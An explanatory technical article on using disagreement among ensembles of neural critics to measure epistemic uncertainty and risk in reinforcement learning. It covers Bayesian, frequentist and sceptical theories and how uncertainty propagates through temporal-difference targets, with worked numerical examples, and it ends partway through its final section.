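# Ensemble disagreement as a measure of epistemic risk in reinforcement learning

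## Value functions, policies and two kinds of uncertainty

Ensemble disagreement is how much the outputs of several neural networks trained for the same purpose differ on the same input. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, the networks usually estimate how much reward will follow from a situation or choose what to do in it. They tend to agree on situations like those in their training data and disagree on others. Researchers therefore treat disagreement as a sign that the program has learned too little about a situation, and many also use it to measure the resulting risk when the program acts.

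Networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, and they can disagree about something that doesn't affect the outcome. The question is therefore when disagreement tracks the error that would lead to a bad decision.

### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each step it observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward (a single number) and a new state. Unlike in supervised learning, nobody tells the agent which action was correct. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the agent's actions also influence which data it sees later, another difference from supervised learning and one that bears directly on ensembles. For example, an agent that always turns left collects no evidence about the road on the right.

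The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. In deep reinforcement learning it is usually a neural network that takes an observation as input and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The action with the highest immediate reward may not bring the highest return. Bista's example is a drone that serves as a flying base station for a wireless network. When its battery is low, staying above a dense cluster of users gives the highest immediate reward, but flying off to recharge may bring a higher return. The discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count toward the return. In Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86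 when γ is 0.99, and for 0.84 after 17 steps. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds.

A value function predicts the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q is more convenient for choosing actions, because the agent can compare the available actions and take the one with the highest value. A network that estimates V or Q is usually called a critic. In actor-critic methods, the critic's estimates guide the training of a separate policy network, the actor.

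Values of neighbouring states depend on each other. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, s′:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation, where E is an average over chance. For the best possible policy, the equation for Q assumes the best action at the next state: Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)], where the maximum is over the next actions a′.

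Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the equation into a training rule. After each step the critic's estimate moves part of the way towards a target, r + γV(s′):

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here η is a small learning rate. Suppose the critic estimates the value of the present state at 10 and the next state at 12, and the agent receives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 the target is 1 + 10.8 = 11.8, and with η = 0.1 the estimate for the present state rises from 10 to 10.18. Only the reward of 1 is observed; the other 10.8 is the critic's discounted estimate for the next state, and any error in it passes into the estimate for the present state. The critics in an ensemble can each have their own target or all share one, and this choice affects how far their estimates can diverge.

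### Chance and ignorance

An agent that expects a return of 10 may get something else for two reasons. The environment may be random, so that the same action in the same state yields 0 one time and 20 the next. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The agent's estimate may also be wrong because it has seen too little data, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the usual practical test, which is that more data can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

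Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the observer. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Most people would call the outcome pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance, so uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric would become epistemic. Similarly, gusts of wind are noise to a drone without a wind sensor, but a drone with one can learn about them. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the distinction as a modelling convention that depends on the chosen features and class of model.

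A value function already averages over random outcomes. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 20 on the toss of a fair coin, its correct value is 10, and well-trained critics with plenty of data will all estimate a value near 10. Their agreement doesn't indicate how much the reward varies. Disagreement among ordinary critics therefore doesn't measure aleatoric uncertainty, except to the extent that noisy, limited data makes their estimates differ.

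Whether disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty depends on the definition. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe seven schools of thought about the two kinds of uncertainty and give a small example in which they conflict. A learner must estimate the probability that an answer is yes, and its data leave only two candidates, 0 and 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the candidates, but close to zero if it means how many candidates remain. If it means distance from the training data, the example gives no fixed answer, because it does not specify where the data lie. Eighteen months later another position paper, *Position* (2026), cited their work and still described the definitions as varying substantially. The dispute matters in practice because an ensemble measures disagreement by construction, while many of its users want to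 know how far they are from the data and have to hope that disagreement reflects that distance.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) raises a different objection, that a model's uncertainty describes the model's own beliefs, which may not match reality. The paper also defines uncertainty relative to a decision, as the loss one expects after acting as well as one's beliefs allow. This expected loss is the variance when the task is to estimate a number under squared error, and the entropy when it is to state probabilities under a logarithmic penalty. The appropriate measure of uncertainty therefore depends on the decision, and there is no special reason to use the spread of critics' values until someone specifies the agent's loss.

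### Epistemic risk

Risk depends on consequences as well as uncertainty. An agent trying to reach the kitchen may not know which of two doors leads there, but it runs no risk if both do.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates ignorance from known danger in a small driving task. A car must reach a target cell on a grid, and the short route crosses a hazard that appears only *k* times in the data. One planner uses a set of crash probabilities that fit the data, and another uses only the single best-fitting estimate. Both apply the same cautious rule, based on the average of the worst outcomes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). The planner with a single estimate is unsafe until the hazard has been observed often enough. The planner with the set always avoids the short route, at first in response to epistemic risk, because the crash probability could be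 high, and later because the data show that it is high.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a precise form. Their motivating case was also driving, where they regard the systems as nearly deterministic and most uncertainty as missing information. The agent holds a belief over possible worlds, each a complete account of how the environment responds to actions. Write μ for a world, ξ(μ) for the probability the agent assigns to it, and R for the return. A utility function U expresses the attitude to risk: a concave U, one that flattens as returns grow, makes losses weigh more than equal gains. The usual approach applies U to each return that chance might produce inside a world, and then averages over worlds:

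Σ ξ(μ) · E[U(R) | μ]

The epistemic version first averages out chance inside each world, and applies U to the result:

Σ ξ(μ) · U(E[R | μ])

Suppose an agent can take an old road or a new one. In every world the agent considers possible, the old road gives a return of 0 or 20 with equal probability, so its expected return is always 10. The new road always gives the same return, either 0 or 20, and the agent assigns each possibility a probability of one half. The usual formula scores the roads equally, because the agent has an equal chance of 0 and 20 on each. Under the epistemic formula, the old road is worth U(10) and the new one is worth the average of U(0) and U(20), which is lower for any strictly concave U.

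Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use an exponential utility with a parameter β, negative for aversion to risk and positive for appetite. On the scale of returns, the epistemic value of a policy is then

(1/β) log Σ ξ(μ) exp(β E[R | μ])

With β = −0.1, the old road keeps its value of 10 and the new road falls to about 5.66. For β near zero, the expression is approximately the mean across worlds plus β/2 times the variance across worlds. One of the paper's algorithms keeps a separate Q-function for every possible world and scores an action by averaging U(Q) over them. Replacing each world's Q-function with a trained network and weighting the networks equally gives an ensemble of critics, and the variance across the ensemble then takes the place of the variance across worlds.

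The paper's experiments offer only modest support. In a gridworld, over about 100 runs, the risk-averse agent behaved almost exactly like the neutral one, with a minor difference in the number of falls. In an option-pricing task, the mildest aversion (β = −0.001) produced overly cautious behaviour while stronger settings looked much like ordinary training, the reverse of what one would expect. The definition proved more useful than the results, and *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) applied it to actual ensembles. It used several learners to represent epistemic uncertainty, and each learner predicted a whole distribution of returns to represent chance.

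In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) give the modern general form, which treats the transition probabilities as random and applies a chosen risk measure to a policy's value across them. Taking the worst case gives robust planning, the mean gives planning for the average world, and a low percentile gives something in between. They also prove that, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, and under mild further conditions, only the worst case, the best case and the mean are compatible with Bellman-style recursion. A moderate aversion to epistemic risk, which is what most people would want, is therefore incompatible with it, and methods that build such an aversion into step-by-step value updates are approximations even without a neural network.

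### How an ensemble produces a spread

The practice descends from the bootstrap, a statistical method for judging how far an estimate might have come out differently. From a dataset of N items one draws N items at random with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats. The scatter of the recomputed estimates stands in for the scatter that fresh data would have produced. (Reinforcement learning also uses "bootstrapping" for something else, the use of a critic's own estimates in its targets.)

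Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) brought the method to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*. DQN, the deep Q-network, is a neural network trained by Q-learning. Their version split the upper part of the network into separate "heads", each with its own Q-values and targets, and used ten heads for Atari games. In principle, each head would learn from its own resampled share of the experience, but on Atari the algorithm performed about equally well however much data the heads shared, so the team trained every head on all of it. The heads then differed only because of their random starting weights and separate targets. Osband and colleagues thought this was enough for their setting but warned that it would not work in all situations.

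Shortly afterwards, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016; usually dated 2017, when it was published) introduced the standard method outside reinforcement learning. The method trains several networks, five by default, on the full dataset, each with different random starting weights and a different random data order. In their experiments, training each network on a bootstrap sample instead gave worse results. A bootstrap sample contains on average only about 63% of the distinct items in the original dataset, because the chance of drawing a given item at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1 − 1/e as the number of items N grows. Neural networks do worse with less data, and random starting weights already make the networks differ. It takes a theory to explain why random starts have this effect and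 whether the differences are of the right kind.

Gillis and Trappenberg report that ensembles of five networks are still common in 2026, because computation grows in proportion to the number of networks while the returns diminish. They call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty in deep learning, but add that the advantage narrows once individual networks are properly calibrated. The benchmarks behind that reputation come mostly from supervised prediction, where the targets are fixed data rather than the network's own estimates. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also had each network predict a variance. They showed on a toy problem that this worked better than using only the spread of networks trained on squared error, which is what an ensemble of ordinary critics relies on.

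The computation itself is simple. Take five critics and two states:

| | Critics' values | Mean | Spread | Mean minus one spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9, 10.2 | 10 | 0.14 | 9.86 |
| Unfamiliar state | 4, 16, 9, 13, 8 | 10 | 4.15 | 5.85 |

The spread is the standard deviation. In the unfamiliar state the values differ from the mean by −6, 6, −1, 3 and −2. The squares add up to 86, so the variance is 86/5 = 17.2 and the standard deviation is about 4.15. Some programs divide by four, one less than the number of members, which raises the spread to 4.64, a difference of about 12% because there are so few critics. An agent that uses only the mean has no reason to prefer either state, but one that subtracts the spread, and so acts on a lower confidence bound, strongly prefers the familiar one.

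The table does not show the true values. If the true value of the familiar state is 3, all five critics share a large error that the spread of 0.14 does not reflect. If the true value of the unfamiliar state is 10, the mean is correct and the subtraction makes the agent pass up a good option. Policy networks can be compared in the same way, by their actions or action probabilities, but the spread is then not in units of reward. Two policies may also differ over a choice that hardly affects the return.

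### Three uses of the spread

The spread of an ensemble's estimates can serve as an exploration bonus, raising the value of uncertain actions so that the agent tries them. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) obtains such a bonus from a risk-seeking exponential utility. The spread can also serve as a penalty, lowering the value of actions that the data do not support. In *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022), an agent learning offline, from a fixed dataset, penalises actions on which an ensemble of learned models of the environment disagrees. Finally, a spread above a threshold can trigger an alarm that stops the agent or calls a human. This use draws on the kind of detection in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), which flags novel scenarios by the variance among networks' predictions of collisions.

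Exploration, offline learning and failure alarms can all use the spread of the critics' estimates, but they have different requirements for it. An exploring agent can tolerate a poor spread for a while, because it gathers new data that correct the critics. An offline agent gets no such correction, and because it picks the actions with the highest estimates, it tends to choose actions whose values the critics all overestimate. For an alarm, the size of the spread hardly matters as long as it is larger before failures than at other times.

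## What theory says the spread of an ensemble measures

Members of a standard deep ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of their data, so their spread after training measures how much that randomness still affects their predictions. The theory is clearest when the targets are fixed, as in ordinary supervised learning. In temporal-difference learning, the targets change with the critic's estimates, and the theory does not carry over unchanged.

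### Two weights and one data point

Take a model with two inputs and two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Each member starts with its own random w₁ and w₂, both from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gradient descent then trains every member on a single data point, the input (1, 0) with target 1. The squared error there is (w₁ − 1)², which doesn't involve w₂. Training therefore moves w₁ to 1 in every member and leaves w₂ at its starting value. Afterwards each member predicts

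f(x) = x₁ + w₂x₂

and the standard deviation across members is |x₂|.

At (0, 1) the spread is 1, the same as before training. At (3, 0) it is zero because every member predicts exactly 3, even though (3, 0) is farther from the training point than (0, 1) is. The spread is also zero at (300, 0). Suppose the true function is x₁², which fits the training point perfectly. The true value at (3, 0) is then 9, so every member is wrong by 6 despite their agreement. At (0, 1) the members disagree, but the average prediction of a large ensemble is 0, which is the true value.

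The data point fixes the model in one direction and leaves it free in the other, so members differ only in the free direction. Moving away from the data changes the spread only if the move is at least partly in that direction. Training on the same point a thousand times gives the same spread as training on it once. Changing the target from 1 to 100 moves the predictions at (3, 0) from 3 to 300 but leaves the spread unchanged everywhere.

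### Very wide networks

A very wide neural network is almost linear in its weights, though not in its inputs. Each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data, so its effect on the output stays nearly constant during training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), Θ(x, x′), is the inner product of the output's gradients at x and x′ with respect to the weights. It measures how much a training step on x′ moves the output at x. At infinite width, the NTK is the same for every ensemble member and does not change during training.

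He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, set out what follows for an ensemble trained to convergence on squared error. Write X for the training inputs, Y for their targets and f₀ for a member's random function before training. Let A(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹, a row of numbers giving how strongly a correction at each training input carries over to x. The trained member is then

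f(x) = A(x)Y + [f₀(x) − A(x)f₀(X)]

All members share the term A(x)Y. The bracket differs between them, and contains the starting function minus the part of it that training removes. If k(x, x′) is the covariance of the starting functions across members, the covariance after training is

Σ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − A(x)k(X, x′) − k(x, X)A(x′)ᵀ + A(x)k(X, X)A(x′)ᵀ

The term k(x, x′) is the variation before training. The two negative terms remove the variation correlated with the starting functions' values at the training inputs, which training corrects. Each member starts with different errors, so these corrections are also random, and the last term adds their covariance.

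Setting x′ = x gives the variance at x. At a training input the terms cancel, so the variance is zero. If Θ is zero between x and every training input, A(x) is zero and the members differ at x as much as they did before training. In the two-weight model, k and Θ both equal the inner product, and the formula gives x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁² + x₁² = x₂², as before.

The targets Y appear in the mean but not in the covariance, so in this limit one could compute an ensemble's disagreement before observing any outcomes. Suppose two datasets contain the same states, but returns are steady in one and swing wildly between neighbouring states in the other. Ensembles trained on them will have identical spreads, although the second dataset is evidence of a much more complicated function. Standard Bayesian regression with a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) has the same property when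 its kernel and noise level are fixed in advance.

In networks of finite width, Θ differs from member to member, so the term A(x)Y varies too and the targets affect the spread. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) isolates the variation from the random kernel by subtracting each member's starting function before training, and the variation from the starting functions by averaging the kernel across members. Removing parts of the spread this way significantly changed how well networks detected out-of-distribution inputs, so the two sources are not interchangeable in practice. In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) add that the covariance formula does not apply to critics trained on their own estimates.

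### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible functions, and updates it with data to get a posterior. The posterior's spread is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. An ensemble looks similar, with random starting functions in place of the prior and training in place of Bayes' rule.

At infinite width the match is exact only if k and Θ are proportional, a condition that He and colleagues credit to earlier work. The two-weight model meets this condition. An ordinary wide network does not, because its Θ includes contributions from the weights in every layer, while the variance of its starting function corresponds only to the last layer's contribution.

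Training by gradient descent can increase an ensemble's variance where Bayesian updating would reduce it. Suppose w₂ in the two-weight model starts with a standard deviation of 2 instead, while w₁ keeps its standard deviation of 1, and the model is trained on the input (1, 1) with target y. Gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount until they add up to y, so w₁ ends at (w₁ − w₂ + y)/2, with a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. The prediction at (1, 0) is w₁, so training raises its variance from 1 to 1.25. Bayesian updating from the same prior would apply four fifths of the correction to w₂, the more uncertain weight, and reduce the variance of w₁ to 0.8.

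He and colleagues correct the mismatch by adding to each member a random function that stays fixed during training and supplies exactly the missing variance. In the infinite-width limit, each trained member is then a sample from a genuine posterior. They prove that these ensembles make more cautious predictions than standard ones in that limit. With finite networks, the modified ensembles did better in several out-of-distribution tests.

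*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) had already used an untrainable random function in reinforcement learning, to address the problem of agents that have not yet found any reward. Resampling such an agent's data yields only zero rewards, so an ensemble of bootstrapped critics may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. In the paper's method, each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one, called its prior function, and training fits the sum to the data. Near the data, the trainable network cancels the prior function and the members agree. Elsewhere, training does not force this cancellation, so the members still disagree.

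For linear models with normally distributed noise, the result matches the Bayesian posterior exactly. Let σ² be the variance of the noise, and let the prior give each weight a variance of λ. To produce one member, add fresh noise of variance σ² to every target yᵢ to get ỹᵢ, draw a set of weights θ̃ from the prior, and find the θ that minimises

Σ (ỹᵢ − θᵀxᵢ)² + (σ²/λ)‖θ − θ̃‖²

The minimising θ is a random draw from the posterior. An equivalent version keeps θ̃ as a fixed function and trains a second function that is added to it, and this is the version that carries over to neural networks.

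In the original two-weight model, with σ² = λ = 1 and a prior mean of zero, this gives w₁ = (ỹ + w̃₁)/2, with a variance of one half. The spread is now about 0.71 at the training point and 2.12 at (3, 0), so disagreement grows with distance along the x₁ axis, where the members of an ordinary ensemble agreed. The spread also shrinks with more data, falling to about 0.30 at (3, 0) after 100 observations at (1, 0). Osband and colleagues criticise dropout, a method that needs less computation and switches off random parts of a single network, because its spread stays the same when the dataset is duplicated. The ordinary ensemble in the two-weight example has the same fault.

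The exact match does not hold for nonlinear networks, and Osband and colleagues present the linear case as a sanity check. The prior also has to be chosen. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, makes this choice explicit by placing the prior on the distribution that generates the data. After n observations, the expected data distribution gives weight n/(α + n) to the observed points and α/(α + n) to a base distribution chosen beforehand. As α approaches zero, the method reduces to the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives random weights to the observed points alone. For larger α, the network also trains on synthetic points drawn from the base distribution, which supply the uncertainty in regions without data.

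The size of the spread far from the data depends on the designer's choice of base distribution, prior function or starting weights. Doubling the scale of the prior functions roughly doubles the disagreement in unvisited states, even though the agent has no more data. The spread may still rank these states usefully, but a spread of 5 means that errors of about 5 are likely only if the prior was realistic.

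### The frequentist reading

A frequentist asks how much the prediction would change if one collected the data again and retrained. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) connects this question to the Bayesian one for classification. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. For an ensemble, this is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. If there are two classes, and one member gives the first class a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If both members gave 0.5, all of these entropies would be 1 bit and the mutual information would be zero.

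Jain and Bates estimate this quantity with a bootstrap. They put random weights on the training examples, refit the model, repeat, and compute the mutual information across the fits. They prove that the ratio of the estimate to the Bayesian quantity approaches 1 as the dataset size n grows, and that both shrink in proportion to 1/n.

Jain and Bates's estimate has two parts. One is the variation between datasets, after averaging over the random seeds that set the starting weights and data order. The other is the variation between seeds on the same dataset. A deep ensemble measures only the variation between seeds, and it uses the full dataset instead of a reweighted one. To compare the two parts, Jain and Bates trained an ensemble on each of many reweighted datasets. With ensembles of 25, this takes 625 networks in addition to the ordinary ensemble.

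| Task | Dataset part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of deep ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, 900 training images) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The first two columns of numbers are slopes of lines fitted across test examples. The seed part was larger in all four tasks, and deep ensembles reproduced both its size and its ranking of examples. The dataset part mattered most for the skin lesions, where data were scarcest. Its slope for CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.24 when Jain and Bates resampled in the classic way, which leaves some examples out, and was 0.21 with only 5% of the data. The seed part was still larger in both cases.

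These experiments explain why a deep ensemble loses little by training every member on the same data, but they are weaker evidence that its spread is the right size. The theorem assumes that the model can express the truth and that its best parameters are unique, and Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions look tenuous for deep networks. If each reweighted dataset had a unique best fit and training found it, the seed would contribute nothing to the spread. In the experiments, the seed accounted for most of the spread, so they did not meet the conditions under which the theorem shows the estimate to be correct.

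It is also debatable whether variation between seeds reflects ignorance about the world. Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners who want to reduce uncertainty may do better to train a bigger ensemble than to collect more data. Averaging more networks removes the random component of the prediction, but it adds no information about the environment, and epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the kind that such information reduces.

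*Position*, a position paper by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, draws a less favourable conclusion from the same division. They trained 200 networks on a synthetic regression problem, with 10 seeds for each of 20 freshly drawn datasets, and compared the total variance with the spread of an ordinary ensemble of ten. The ensemble captured the variation between seeds but underestimated the total. Bootstrapped ensembles also fell short, because resampling cannot produce data unlike the data already collected. The two groups agree on what a deep ensemble omits, and how much the omission matters varies by task. Neither group tested critics, whose training data come from the agent's own choices. The bootstrap theorem also assumes independent examples, whereas successive experiences in an episode depend on each other.

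### The sceptical reading

Sceptics argue that the spread of modern ensembles mostly measures how much a bigger network would help. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on image classifiers. A classifier outputs probabilities, so each network already expresses some uncertainty, and an ensemble's total uncertainty is the average of these individual uncertainties plus the variance between members. The variance was higher on out-of-distribution images, as expected. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same for both. The differences were either a few percentage points or too small to be statistically significant, so the spread added very little information beyond a single network's own uncertainty.

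They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of similar accuracy. Both improved most over a single small network on largely the same images. For the squared-error score they used, the average gain from ensembling on an image equals the variance between members, so the variance is closely related to the gain from extra capacity.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a version of this for random-feature models, networks in which training adjusts only the last layer and the earlier layers keep their random starting values. When each model has more features than there are data points, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. The variance between members is therefore the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide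 model's prediction.

If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance at x is

r²(x) · ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1)

Here D is the number of features, N the number of data points, h the infinitely wide model's fitted function and ‖h‖ a measure of its size and roughness. The factor r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, so the spread ranks inputs exactly as Bayesian uncertainty does. The targets affect the spread through ‖h‖, which is the same for all inputs, so doubling every target doubles the spread everywhere. With 6 data points, going from 200 features to 393 halves the variance even though no data have been added. For more realistic features, even the ranking can differ from the Bayesian one. With 6 data points and 200 ReLU features, a kind common in neural networks, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble's variance and the Bayesian variance differed substantially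 across the range of inputs. They conclude that the spread generally has no conventional interpretation as uncertainty.

However, their result covers only one of the two sources of randomness. The trainable weights in their models effectively start at zero, so there is no random starting function and all the variation comes from the random features. That variation disappears as the models grow wider. In the NTK limit, each member keeps its random starting function wherever the data do not remove it, so infinitely wide members still disagree. Randomized prior functions add more variation that persists at infinite width. The sceptical theorem therefore poorly describes ensembles designed to have a prior, and it applies best where starting functions are small.

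The experiments of Abe and colleagues also apply only partly to reinforcement learning. An ordinary critic outputs a single number with no measure of uncertainty, so it lacks the signal that made the spread redundant for classifiers. The unfamiliar images in the experiments were also fairly mild departures from the training data, such as new photographs of the same classes and blurred or foggy versions of familiar ones. The finding still shows that disagreement must be compared with simpler signals to establish that it adds anything, because a higher spread on unfamiliar inputs is not enough.

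In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) answers the critics with a testable condition. It groups together all inputs for which the ensemble gives the same set of probabilities. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the event happens as often as the members predict on average. If three members give 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in one group and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in another, calibration requires the event to happen half the time in both. The members' variance, about 0.007 in the first group and 0.107 in the second, then equals their average squared error around the true frequency.

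Hoarau also proves that in a calibrated model the spread contains no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides, and so cannot reveal bias. The guarantee holds on average within each group. If the true probability is 0.2 for half of a group and 0.8 for the other half, a mean prediction of 0.5 meets the calibration condition but is wrong by 0.3 on every input. Checking the condition also requires labelled outcomes from the situations of interest, and these are scarce in the unfamiliar states where the check would be most useful.

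### Errors that leave no spread

For any input with true value v, the members' predictions fᵢ and their mean f̄ satisfy an exact identity:

average of (fᵢ − v)² = (f̄ − v)² + variance of the fᵢ

The variance is thus a lower limit on the members' average squared error, but it does not limit the error of their mean. For the five critics that valued the familiar state at about 10 when its true value was 3, the average squared error is 49.02, of which 0.02 is variance and 49 is the squared error of their mean.

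*Position* divides the shared error into two kinds. Approximation error arises when no setting of the weights can represent the true function. Estimation bias arises when some setting could, but finite data and regularisation (the pressure towards simple functions during training) pull the average fit away from it. Large neural networks can approximate almost any function, so Jiménez and colleagues regard estimation bias as the more neglected problem. Their synthetic regression problem has a region where the true function oscillates quickly and the data contain almost no noise. The regularised networks all smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way, so their spread stayed low. Each network also predicted a noise level, and these predictions counted the error as noise in the data. An agent relying on these estimates would mistake a gap in its knowledge for noise that more data could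 not reduce. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately on held-out data and treating the ensemble's estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty.

A posterior covers only functions that the model can express, so even exact Bayesian inference does not solve the problem. In the two-weight example with noisy targets, 100 observations averaging 1 at (1, 0) give a prediction of 2.97 at (3, 0) with a spread of 0.30. If the true function is x₁², the true value at (3, 0) is 9, about 20 spreads from the prediction. More observations at (1, 0) would shrink the spread but barely change the error.

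A richer model can make such an error visible. Suppose the model trained without noise on the one point also has a third weight, for the input x₁², with the same random start. The data point now fixes only the sum of w₁ and the new weight, so members split that sum differently between the linear and quadratic terms. At (3, 0), their mean prediction becomes 6 and their spread rises from zero to about 4.24. The mean is still wrong by 3, but that is now less than one spread. The members disagree there only because they can now represent more than one explanation of the same data.

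## How disagreement passes through temporal-difference learning

The value of a state adds up the rewards that follow it, so uncertainty about the value must include uncertainty about states the agent reaches later. A robot may have driven down a corridor a thousand times, but its estimate of the corridor's value can still be uncertain if its policy then leads into a room it has never entered. Zanger and colleagues call this value uncertainty, and they call uncertainty about only the next reward or next state myopic.

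In TD learning, ignorance about later states passes back to earlier states through the targets. *Epistemic Bellman Operators* (van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith, 2025) points out that existing algorithms treat the uncertainty in these targets differently. In an ensemble, the choice between separate and shared targets affects whether the members' disagreement at early states reflects ignorance about later states at all.

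### A chain with one untried action

An example adapted from Zanger and colleagues has a chain of three states. The data come from an agent that always took action a, which leads from s₁ to s₂ and from s₂ to s₃ with no reward. The critics estimate the value of a different policy, which takes a in s₁ and s₂ but b in s₃, an action that never occurs in the data. Each critic stores a separate number for every state-action pair, so its estimate for b in s₃ stays at its random starting value. In this example, these starting values have a mean of 10 and a spread of 1 across the critics, and the discount factor is 0.7.

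With independent targets, each critic's own estimate carries back to earlier states. A critic that starts at 11 for b in s₃ learns 7.7 for s₂ and 5.39 for s₁, while one that starts at 9 learns 6.3 and 4.41. Each step back multiplies the spread between the critics by 0.7.

With a shared cautious target, all critics train on the ensemble's lower confidence bound for the next state, which in this example is the mean minus one spread. The bound at s₃ is 9, so every critic learns 6.3 for s₂ and then 4.41 for s₁.

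| | Independent: mean | Independent: spread | Shared: mean | Shared: spread | Lower bound, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b in s₃ | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| a in s₂ | 7 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| a in s₁ | 4.9 | 0.49 | 4.41 | 0 | 4.41 |

An agent that acts on the lower bound behaves identically under both schemes, but an alarm based on the spread behaves differently. With shared targets, the alarm does not go off at s₁ or s₂, although the policy is heading for an untried action. The caution lowers the mean instead of widening the spread, so the mean no longer estimates the expected return.

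More data on a in s₁ and s₂ would leave the independent spreads at 0.49 and 0.7, because only trying b in s₃ can reduce them. The spreads also depend on the policy. If the policy took a in s₃ as well, the data would cover the whole route and the critics would agree everywhere.

On a longer chain, Zanger and colleagues trained an ensemble of 128 neural critics for policies that differed in how often they took the untried action. The ensemble's variance was highest in the early states, where a policy still has many chances to take that action. It was low near the end of the chain and for policies that rarely took the action. Discounting shrinks each later state's contribution to the variance at earlier states, but contributions from several later states can add up.

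### Combining the leftovers before or after measuring their spread

In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found that shared cautious targets were the most common choice in the literature they reviewed. For example, many algorithms for robot-control tasks train two critics on the lower of their estimates. The paper's main theorem compares shared and independent targets for infinitely wide networks with a fixed policy and dataset.

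Write X for the state-action pairs in the data, R for the rewards that followed them, and X′ for the next states paired with the actions the policy would take there. Let C = Θ(X′, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹, where Θ is the neural tangent kernel. C stacks the rows A(x) from the supervised formula, one for each next pair. Two more quantities are needed:

e = Q₀(X′) − C Q₀(X)

B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … + γᵗCᵗ

Here Q₀ is a member's random starting function, and e is the part of it that remains at the next pairs after one round of fitting. The matrix B adds up discounted effects along the transitions in the data, over t further rounds of training. The lower confidence bounds at X′ are then

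Independent targets: BCR − √E[(Be)²]

Shared targets: BCR − B√E[e²]

E is the average over ensemble members, and the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. Both formulas omit a term that goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, provided that γ times the size of C is below 1. Otherwise, training may diverge under either scheme.

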